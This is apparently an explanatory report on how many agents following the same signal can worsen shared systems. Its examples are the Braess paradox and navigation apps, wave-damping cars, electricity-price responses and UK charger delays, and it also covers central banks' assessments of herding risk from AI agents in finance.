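Unlike a song, a road gets worse when a recommender sends many people to it. Drivers who follow navigation apps compete for limited road space, just as devices that follow electricity prices compete for limited power. Their choices are strategic substitutes, meaning that each option becomes less attractive as more users choose it. Users should therefore spread out, but they may not if they all react to the same signal at once.

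### A new road that slows everyone down

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip take longer. The following example comes from the English translation of his paper, *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005), with minutes and thousands of drivers as units. Each hour, 6,000 drivers travel from A to D, through either B or C.

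- The roads from A to B and from C to D are short but narrow. Each takes 10 minutes for every thousand drivers on it.
- The roads from B to D and from A to C are long but wide. Each takes 50 minutes, plus 1 minute for every thousand drivers.

The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes. Then a new road opens from B to C, which takes 10 minutes plus 1 minute for every thousand drivers on it. The first driver to go from A to B to C to D needs only 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 minutes. Others follow until 2,000 drivers use each of the three routes. Each narrow road now carries 4,000 drivers and takes 40 minutes. The old routes take 40 + 52 = 92 minutes, and the new one takes 40 + 12 + 40 = 92. Everyone's trip is now 9 minutes longer, but no driver can save time by switching routes.

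This happens only if enough drivers know about the shortcut. Suppose that only an app reveals it:

| Share of drivers with the app | Trip with the app | Trip without it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 70 minutes | 83 minutes |
| One-sixth | 81 minutes | 87.5 minutes |
| One-third or more | 92 minutes | 92 minutes |

A company that tested the app on one-sixth of drivers would find that its users arrived 6.5 minutes earlier than other drivers, but the average trip for all drivers would have risen from 83 to about 86 minutes. The last row also assumes that the app stops recommending the shortcut once it is no faster. If the app relied on an old traffic reading and sent all 6,000 drivers that way, the correction would again overshoot, and each trip would take 136 minutes.

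The paradox depends on how busy the roads are. In this example it occurs only with between about 2,580 and 8,890 drivers an hour, according to *The Braess Paradox* (Nagurney and Nagurney, 2020). The new road saves time when there are fewer drivers than that, and nobody uses it when there are more. Tolls can also prevent the paradox. If drivers had to pay the equivalent of 30 minutes on each narrow road and 3 minutes on each wide one, they would avoid the shortcut and the trip would again take 83 minutes.

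Nagurney and Nagurney list several cities where traffic reportedly improved after a road closed, including Stuttgart, Seoul and New York, which shut 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990. Many of these accounts come from newspapers, and some drivers may have stayed at home, so the list is weak evidence of how common the paradox is.

### Traffic as more drivers follow an app

The main evidence on the effects of rising app use comes from simulations. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They estimated where people travel from GPS records of real cars and obtained routes from six services, including Google Maps, Bing Maps and three versions of TomTom. They then raised the share of drivers following a service from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. The other drivers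 took roughly the fastest route, with random errors.

Drivers used slightly more of the road network at first, but then converged on fewer roads. When everyone followed a navigation service, drivers together used 12 to 14 per cent fewer road segments in Florence than when nobody did, 4 to 7 per cent fewer in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent fewer in Rome. Major roads make up about 6 per cent of the network, but their share of Florence's traffic emissions doubled from 18 to 36 per cent.

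In light traffic, the services usually reduced carbon dioxide emissions, and more use generally meant a larger reduction. In heavy traffic, the results differed by city:

- In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70 to 80 per cent of drivers followed a service.
- In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services kept reducing emissions all the way to full adoption, by 19 to 22 per cent. Bing Maps and Mapbox did best at 60 to 70 per cent.
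- In Rome, the best share ranged from 20 to 70 per cent. With four of the six services, emissions at high adoption exceeded the level with no app at all, by between 0.5 and 9.1 per cent.

Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on where the services send people. In Rome they directed drivers to major roads that were already busy, whereas in Milan those roads had spare capacity. A simpler simulation on a grid of streets supports this. Emissions kept falling as adoption rose when all the cars travelled between the same two points, but the gains levelled off when two streams of traffic crossed in the middle.

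Using several services didn't solve the problem, because their routes overlapped by 76 per cent on average. A TomTom option designed to save fuel followed the same pattern. A route that saves fuel for one driver may not save fuel when thousands take it.

The simulated services recommended routes from typical traffic, not live conditions, so they could not divert drivers from a jam their own advice had caused. Live data might relieve such jams or, if drivers all responded at once, move them elsewhere. Cornacchia and colleagues expect the feedback between apps and traffic to worsen the concentration, but did not test this.

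*Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021) is also a simulation, though one calibrated with observed traffic in Salt Lake City. Drivers who followed Google Maps saved 6.5 per cent of their travel time and 1.7 per cent of their emissions. The data were collected during the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were unusually quiet. The researchers expect larger benefits in heavier traffic, but the Italian results suggest that this depends on how many drivers use the app.

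A real-world test would be difficult. Cornacchia and colleagues point out that an app company sees only its own users, that accidents and roadworks make every day different, and that a citywide experiment would need drivers' consent. Observers have linked apps to jams on particular streets, but these cases don't show whether traffic across the whole city got better or worse.

### One car on a ring road

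Dense traffic can jam without an accident or a bottleneck. When one driver slows slightly, the next brakes a little harder, and so on, until cars further back stop completely. The jam then travels backwards along the road as a stop-and-go wave. This positive feedback comes from the way people drive.

Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether one car could end a stop-and-go wave. They placed 21 cars on a circular track 260 metres long and told the drivers to follow the car ahead and close any gap. In one car, software could take over the accelerator and brake while a person steered. Under software control, this car drove at a steady target speed unless it got too close to the car in front. The gap between them grew when the car in front sped up and shrank when it slowed, so the software rarely had to brake and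 the cars behind had no wave to pass on.

A wave appeared after 79 seconds. The software took control 47 seconds later, and the researchers then varied its target speed:

| Stage | Variation in speed (m/s) | Fuel (litres per 100 km) | Hard braking (per car per km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only, with a wave | 3.31 | 24.6 | 8.58 | 1,827 |
| Target 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 18.0 | 3.45 | 1,780 |
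| Target 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 15.0 | 0.21 | 1,915 |
| Target 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 14.1 | 0.12 | 2,085 |
| Target 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 17.7 | 2.50 | 1,952 |
| Target 7.5 m/s again | 1.14 | 16.7 | 0.31 | 1,938 |
| People only again | 1.44 | 17.4 | 2.95 | 2,133 |

At 7.5 metres per second, speeds varied 81 per cent less than during the wave, and the cars used 43 per cent less fuel. At 8 metres per second, the car was set to go faster than the traffic around it, so it kept catching up and braking, and the wave returned. The wave also returned after the driver took over from the software.

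This is the clearest physical evidence that a small minority of agents can stabilise a system of people. Fewer than 5 per cent of the cars changed their behaviour, and the other drivers needed no new instructions, just as people needed none when slightly random bots helped their groups solve a colour puzzle. The evidence on traffic flow is weaker. Flow rose by 14 per cent at the best setting, but it was even higher after the software was switched off, so the software may not explain the whole increase.

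In a further run, a trained person drove at a steady speed without automation, which cut the variation in speed by about half and fuel use by 22 per cent. The benefit therefore came from the style of driving, which software can maintain more consistently. In another run, the software set its own target speed from the car's average speed over the previous 38 seconds. Variation fell by 55 per cent and fuel use by 28 per cent, but 2.5 per cent fewer cars got through per hour.

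Each run lasted 10 minutes at most, and nobody could overtake. On a motorway, drivers in other lanes might move into the gap that the controlled car needs.

Automation alone does not have this effect. In *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested six automated cars that each stayed 1.5 seconds behind the car in front. When only these six followed a lead car, speed swings grew slightly along the line. In a line of 20 cars, where they made up almost a third of the followers, they had no significant effect on the swings, so they did less than the single car designed to absorb waves.

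### A hundred cars on a Tennessee motorway

In November 2022 a larger team, including several of the ring-road researchers, tested the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Their system, described in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024), ran on 100 cars of three models. According to the project's summary, *CIRCLES*, these cars made up about 2 per cent or more of local traffic.

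A central computer suggested speeds to the cars based on conditions further ahead. Its outside traffic data were about three minutes old, so it combined them with reports the test cars sent every second. Software in each car then adjusted the suggested speed using the car's own sensors. A driver could therefore slow gently before reaching a jam, and the car could still react at once if the vehicle in front braked. Roadside cameras tracked all the traffic on about four miles of the motorway. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) reports that the system had 276 cameras by 2024. The paper used nine weeks of the system's recordings and found stop-and-go waves on every morning it analysed.

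Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that, during the test, a single car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced the swings in speed in dense traffic. Other drivers were free to change lanes, so the effect does not depend on a closed single-lane track. The effect was local, however, and does not show that the whole motorway ran better.

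The estimates of energy savings are less certain. In simulations of jams recorded on the same motorway, *Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (2023) found average savings of over 15 per cent when 4 per cent of cars were automated. For the road test, brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, gives savings of 15 to 20 per cent around the controlled cars. Cameras record how cars move but not how much fuel they use, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) acknowledges that the project's energy results rely heavily on models that estimate fuel use from movement. The ring-road experiment's figures are more reliable because it measured fuel use inside each car, but its road was less realistic.

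### Devices that wait for the cheap hour

Electricity suppliers often charge less at night to move demand away from the evening. If enough devices wait for the lower price, they create a new peak when it begins.

Suppose 1,000 homes use 2 kilowatts each at 7 p.m. and half a kilowatt each at midnight, when a cheap rate starts. Four hundred of them also have an electric car that needs two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. If every charger starts at midnight, demand jumps from 500 to 3,300 kilowatts, well above the evening peak of 2,000. If charging were staggered over six hours, demand would average about 1,430 kilowatts. The cars would get the same energy at the same price either way, so a fixed night rate gives owners no financial reason to stagger charging.

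An electricity price that rose with demand would add negative feedback, but the feedback can be too strong. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) models a market where a grid operator sets each price from a forecast of demand, without knowing how consumers will respond to that price. In the simplest version, the operator expects demand to be the same as in the last period.

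Stability then depends on a ratio, θ. It compares how strongly consumers change their use when the price changes by 1 per cent with how strongly producers change their output. If a price is too high, consumers cut back, and the operator then sets the next one too low. As in the earlier example of an overshooting price, a weak response makes these errors shrink and a strong one makes them grow. Here the dividing line is a θ of 1. Below 1, Roozbehani and colleagues prove that volatility cannot exceed a limit proportional to

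1 / (1 − θ)

which is five times as high at θ = 0.9 as at θ = 0.5. Home batteries and automated devices make consumers respond more strongly to prices, so they raise θ.

Consumers who ignore the price dampen the overall response, so the share who take part matters. If θ would be 1.5 with everyone taking part, it is only about 0.3 when participants account for a fifth of demand. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that a small group of participants would not severely destabilise the system. In their simulations, volatility rose as the fixed part of demand shrank. In one extreme case, volatility was 51 times as high as in a market where consumers didn't see the changing price.

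These results come from theory and simulation, not measurements of a real grid. The model also assumes that power stations can adjust as needed and that supply is predictable. Roozbehani and colleagues accept that, when wind or solar power varies a lot, responsive consumers may be worth having despite the extra volatility. Agents could also tell the operator in advance how much power they would use at each price, so the operator would have to guess less about demand. The paper leaves open how valuable this information would be.

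### Ten minutes of randomness

British law requires a simpler safeguard. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021*, home and workplace chargers must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen again each time to the nearest second. They must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. The delays are meant to keep the grid stable when many chargers are in use at once, according to BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*.

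The same regulations could lead many chargers to start at once. Their default hours must avoid weekday peaks, defined as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., so 10 p.m. is an obvious time to begin. If a million cars started charging at 7 kilowatts in the same second, demand would jump by 7,000 megawatts. A random delay of up to ten minutes would slow the increase to about 12 megawatts a second, and the 30-minute maximum would slow it to about 4, giving power stations time to respond.

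The delay does little to lower the peak. In the example of the 1,000 homes, all 400 cars would still be charging together from ten past midnight until two o'clock, and demand would still reach 3,300 kilowatts. Lowering the peak requires spreading start times over hours. Energy companies can arrange this by signalling chargers to pause or reschedule charging, and myenergi's *Smart charge point regulations explained* notes that chargers providing this service are exempt from the ten-minute delay. The companies would then have to stagger their commands, since a single instruction to every charger could bring back the sudden jump in demand.

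### When a helpful minority is enough

The three systems differ in more than the number of agents:

| | Navigation apps | Wave-damping car on the ring road | Devices that follow electricity prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the agent senses** | Typical traffic on each road | Its own speed and the gap ahead | A current price or the start of a cheap period |
| **How many react** | Benefits in heavy traffic often fade above 60 to 80 per cent of drivers | One car in 21 or 22 | Trouble begins when a large part of demand responds |
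| **How fast** | Once, before the trip | Many times a second | Every five minutes in the simulations, or immediately at a fixed hour |
| **Whom it is designed to help** | Its user | All the traffic | Its user, unless a rule adds a delay for the grid's sake |

Responding quickly helped on the ring road because the car used fresh readings of its own surroundings and was designed to smooth the traffic. When devices all respond instantly to the same price, they make electricity demand more uneven. Even a route chosen to save one driver's fuel can add to a jam.

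The layout of the system also determines whether a few agents can help. On a single-lane ring, every car behind the controlled one has to match its steadier pace. In Braess's network, if one driver avoids the shortcut, another can take it instead. Up to 4,000 of the 6,000 drivers could refuse to use it and everyone's trip would still take 92 minutes, because the other 2,000 would be enough to fill it.

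Keeping drivers off the shortcut also becomes harder as more of them avoid it. If 5,000 drivers avoided the shortcut, their trips would take 87.5 minutes, while the 1,000 who used it would need only 81. An app that kept its users off the shortcut would therefore risk losing them to one that did not. A carmaker that added wave damping would face less of this pressure, because a car travelling at the average speed of traffic covers the same distance in the same time and uses less fuel.

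## Surveys of use and the judgement of financial authorities

Devices that follow electricity prices cause little trouble while they control a small share of demand. The same may be true of agents in finance, so it matters how much authority they have today. The best figures come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of British financial firms. Most of the firms that answered use agents, but hardly any let them act widely on their own.

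### How much firms delegate

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in a series. It covers 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies, of which 105 answered the full questionnaire, including the questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the results for those 105:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
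|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing a person's approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because a firm can have several kinds of agent. Two per cent of 105 firms is two firms, and even in a random sample, that count would be consistent with a true share from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

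Firms mostly use agents for office work and coding. Only 16 per cent use them for automated messages to customers. No more than 9 per cent expect to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within a year. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades.

The tasks agents perform affect stability more than their level of autonomy does. The portfolio insurers of 1987 followed predefined rules, but their selling probably deepened the crash. An agent with broad autonomy to schedule a firm's meeting rooms could not cause that kind of harm.

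Other surveys give very different figures. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58 per cent of all the firms, compared with 2 per cent in the British survey. Much of the gap probably comes from wording, since an agent that carries out a preset action has some autonomy but not broad autonomy. The meaning of "using" agents varies too. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* summarises a global survey in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents, but only about 21 per cent had got past the pilot stage.

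The previous British survey, in 2024, also produced a figure of 2 per cent, but the two figures cannot be compared to see whether use has changed. The 2024 figure was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decisions, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, whereas the new figure is a share of firms. A firm with 50 uses of AI, one of them fully autonomous, would have 2 per cent on the old measure and count as a whole firm on the new one.

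A count of firms also gives a small insurer the same weight as a large bank. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43 per cent of all reported systems and 62 per cent of those that firms considered highly important. If one or two of these firms let agents trade, the survey's percentages would barely change, but the effect on a market could be large.

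The figures also do not measure how much of finance runs on software of any kind. By 2007, programs already took part in most currency trades on one major platform, but they mostly followed narrow instructions and would probably not count as AI agents today.

Customers' own agents are missing too, although they are the ones that might move deposits. In an April 2026 survey for the FCA of more than 5,000 users of British financial services, a fifth, equivalent to 11 million adults, said they were likely to use AI that acts on its own within goals they have set. This measures interest rather than use, and people often don't do what they tell pollsters they will. Breeden reports that consumers and merchants have so far mainly used agents for recommendations and completed the transactions themselves.

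### Agents that do as they are told

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the British financial system as a whole. According to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the committee judged at its meeting on 19 November 2026 that the use of agents in systemically important functions, those whose failure could harm the whole system, still appeared limited. It had reached a similar view in March, when it also expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly.

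The committee expects agents to bring consumers significant benefits, provided customers set clear limits and someone checks that agents keep to them. It wants quick answers about who is liable when an agent makes a mistake and how customers get their money back. It also wants to be able to trace which agent acted, for whom and with what permission.

These measures deal mainly with agents that disobey or misunderstand their owners. The committee also describes a danger from agents that do exactly what their owners want. If many agents respond similarly to the same information or incentives, they could speed up movements of deposits or investments, amplify market swings and leave firms and authorities less time to react. Testing agents one at a time would not reveal this problem, because each would pass. Tracing could still help. If a bank knew how much of a sudden outflow came from agents,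 it could decide whether to slow those transfers.

Three days before the meeting, Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve had given a similar warning about bank runs that unfold in minutes. Simulated depositors have started runs of this kind, though at banks that researchers designed to be fragile. Neither Barr's warning nor the committee's record includes an estimate of how likely such a run is or how much money would move.

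The committee has firmer evidence of amplification by much simpler means. It reports that funds that had borrowed to buy shares worsened a fall in AI companies' share prices after the US midterm elections of November 2026. In South Korea, funds that promise a multiple of the market's daily return had the same effect. Like the hedge funds of August 2007, such funds have to sell after a fall to restore the ratio of their holdings to investors' money. In both episodes the damage to other markets was limited.

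### Disagreement about new rules

In a June 2026 speech, Breeden went further on possible remedies than the committee's record, asking whether markets need safeguards like circuit breakers or "kill switches" to limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also suggested that trading agents might take public goals into account. For example, an agent could be instructed to sell more slowly when prices are already falling fast. A firm that did this alone would lose money to rivals that sold first, so the idea would probably need a rule that applied to everyone.

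Some news reports made this sound more settled than it was. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* describes a possible shift in the Bank's approach, but Breeden had listed the switches among ideas to explore and said only that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed". In November Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify market swings and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), Hall stressed governance, accountability and agents' compliance with existing rules. He did not call for new regulations.

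Officials elsewhere are also divided or undecided. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in November 2025 that AI trading could make markets either more or less stable. A month later, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, published a report on the features of AI that could worsen existing weaknesses, including similar models, speed, opacity, excessive trust and dependence on a few suppliers. The advisers recommended that authorities review circuit breakers and how much capital and cash banks must hold. They did not estimate how often AI would cause such problems.

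### Parliament's criticism and the Bank's reply

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests, and it wanted the Treasury to bring the main AI and cloud companies under financial regulators' oversight by the end of the year.

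The Bank rejected the description in April, in Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The letter lists meetings with firms, a forum for industry and regulators, the survey that appeared in October, and simulations of how trading agents might herd. The Bank agrees that stress tests are useful and promises to build AI scenarios into existing exercises, but does not commit to a separate AI stress test.

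The Bank can fairly reply that there is little to test while so few firms let agents trade, but waiting is risky if adoption is quick. The survey runs only every two years, and a popular banking app could give millions of customers an agent in a single update. The Bank would have to rely on its other contacts with firms to notice in time. It also supervises only some of the firms that matter, and has to ask others, including many investment funds, what they are doing.

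The request about suppliers has produced more visible results. The Treasury named Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle as "critical third parties" on 10 July 2026, according to techUK's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, and added five more suppliers in November. Regulators can now oversee the services these companies provide to the financial sector. The Financial Policy Committee thinks this oversight will only partly address the risks from the most advanced AI.

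### What people mean by AI risk

When the Federal Reserve asked its contacts in financial markets about threats to stability, 87 per cent named AI. They were mostly concerned about cyberattacks, how companies finance their AI spending, and high AI share prices. A collapse in those share prices could hurt banks and pension funds even if agents placed no trades, so the figure is not evidence that 87 per cent of these contacts expect agents to destabilise markets.

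British firms have similar priorities. In the October survey, 57 per cent rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyberattacks as high or severe, and 80 per cent expected it to be high or severe within three years. Firms saw amplified cyber risk as the most serious threat to the whole system from widespread AI. Davidson (2026) reports in *BoE Finds More Finance Firms Challenged By AI* that more firms than before named AI as the risk hardest to manage and most likely to occur in another Bank of England survey, published in April. Those firms, too, could have meant any of these dangers.

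Breeden also called cyberattacks the most immediate concern. Officials have become more attentive to AI mainly because of what attackers might do with it, and much less because of anything trading or savings agents have done.

### Shared suppliers and shared decisions

The Financial Policy Committee cites recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as examples of how one supplier's failure can disrupt many firms at once. Such an outage stops agents from acting. Agents that make decisions in the same way can also cause widespread disruption, even when they are working perfectly, if they all sell or withdraw at the same moment.

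Suppose 1,000 savings agents could be set up in one of two ways:

| | The cloud service fails | A false rumour says a bank is failing |
|---|---|---|
| **Four different models, all on one cloud service** | All 1,000 stop | Some may withdraw while others stay |
| **One model, spread evenly over three cloud services** | A third stop | All 1,000 may withdraw |

A backup cloud service would protect the agents in the first row from an outage but would not help with the rumour in the second row. Using different models would help with the rumour only if the models interpreted it differently, but experiments have found that different models often make the same mistakes.

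In the October survey, firms depended heavily on a few suppliers. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of the relationships firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models for 54 per cent. Only a minority of firms had tested a plan for leaving a supplier, and 81 per cent relied on contracts and the supplier's own assurances for their most important outside systems. These figures are good evidence that one outage could affect many firms, but much weaker evidence that agents would make the same trades, since firms may give the same model different data, instructions and limits.

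The two dangers combine when a supplier changes a model. Members of the Artificial Intelligence Consortium (2026), the forum that the Bank and the FCA set up, noted that suppliers often update their products at short notice and that firms have little control over this. An update that made a model react slightly more strongly to falling prices would change the behaviour of every agent using it on the same day. The usual outage alarms might not go off, because nothing would have stopped working.

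An outage can also change how markets and bank customers behave. If a cloud failure stopped the programs that normally buy shares, the remaining sellers would find fewer buyers, as they did in the flash crash of 2010. Customers who could not log in to their bank might think it was in trouble. But an outage that stopped savings agents during a run would give the bank more time. The recent outages do not show which effect would be larger, because agents still play little part in trading shares or moving savings.

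### A simulated market for central banks

Central banks have started to study agents' collective behaviour directly. *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026) describes a simulated financial market that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is working on with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents will act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money between investments. The researchers will compare them with managers that follow simple rules, and look for conditions that make decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June 2026, and its description gives no results.

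A market like this could answer questions that earlier experiments left open. Researchers could give the simulated managers the same bad news many times, raising the share of language-model agents from zero to 100 per cent, and record how far prices fall and how quickly they recover. They could then repeat the test with one model, with several, with different news for each manager, or with a limit on how much each may sell. If separate sources of news reduced the fall in prices but mixing models made almost no difference, regulators would know to encourage variety in news rather than in models. The same set-up could test Breeden's suggestion of giving agents public goals.

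The comparison will depend heavily on which rules the simple managers follow. Suppose a manager keeps 60 per cent of a $100 million fund in shares and the rest in bonds. If shares fall by 20 per cent, the fund is worth $88 million, including $48 million in shares. To return to 60 per cent, the manager has to buy $4.8 million of shares, which supports the price. A manager with a rule to sell after large losses would push the price down further. The same language-model agents could look dangerous compared with the first type of manager and safe compared with the second. A fair test would use the mixture of rules that real funds follow.

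Project Logos is also about investment portfolios, so it will not show whether savings agents would start a bank run. Its description does not mention human participants, so it could show how a market changes when language models replace fixed rules, but not whether the models would do better than the people who manage most portfolios now.

### How much weight a warning deserves

Supervisors are well placed to know how agents are used today, so the committee's judgement that agents have a limited role in important functions deserves considerable weight. It is also consistent with the survey and the reported policies of large trading firms. Supervisors' forecasts, however, rest on much the same theory and simulations that outside researchers use, because agents have been used too little for anyone to observe their effects.

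Supervisors also have an incentive to warn about unlikely events. A warning about a crisis that never comes usually does little harm, but missing a real one can cost the public billions and end careers. When supervisors warn often, a warning does little to change the odds that a danger is real. Suppose, for illustration, that they warn about 95 per cent of the dangers that turn out to be real and 70 per cent of those that don't. Someone who thought a danger had a 10 per cent chance of being real should then raise that to only about 13 per cent after hearing a warning.

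Warnings from several financial authorities may be weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings, because officials' judgements can share an error, as forecasts from similar AI models can. Officials read the same papers, sit on the same international committees and, in Project Logos, work on the same simulation. The governor of the Bank of England also chairs the Financial Stability Board, a global body that called for stronger safeguards on agents in June 2026.

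Officials also have reasons to be reassuring. The Bank of England must support growth as well as stability, and it wants firms to adopt AI responsibly. And while agents handle few trades or payments, they have little opportunity to cause harm, so the lack of visible danger is weak evidence that they are safe.

Warnings can prompt precautions that change the outcome. The Financial Policy Committee notes that some banks have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. If such limits spread and no agent-driven run occurs, it will be hard to tell whether the danger was small or the precautions worked.
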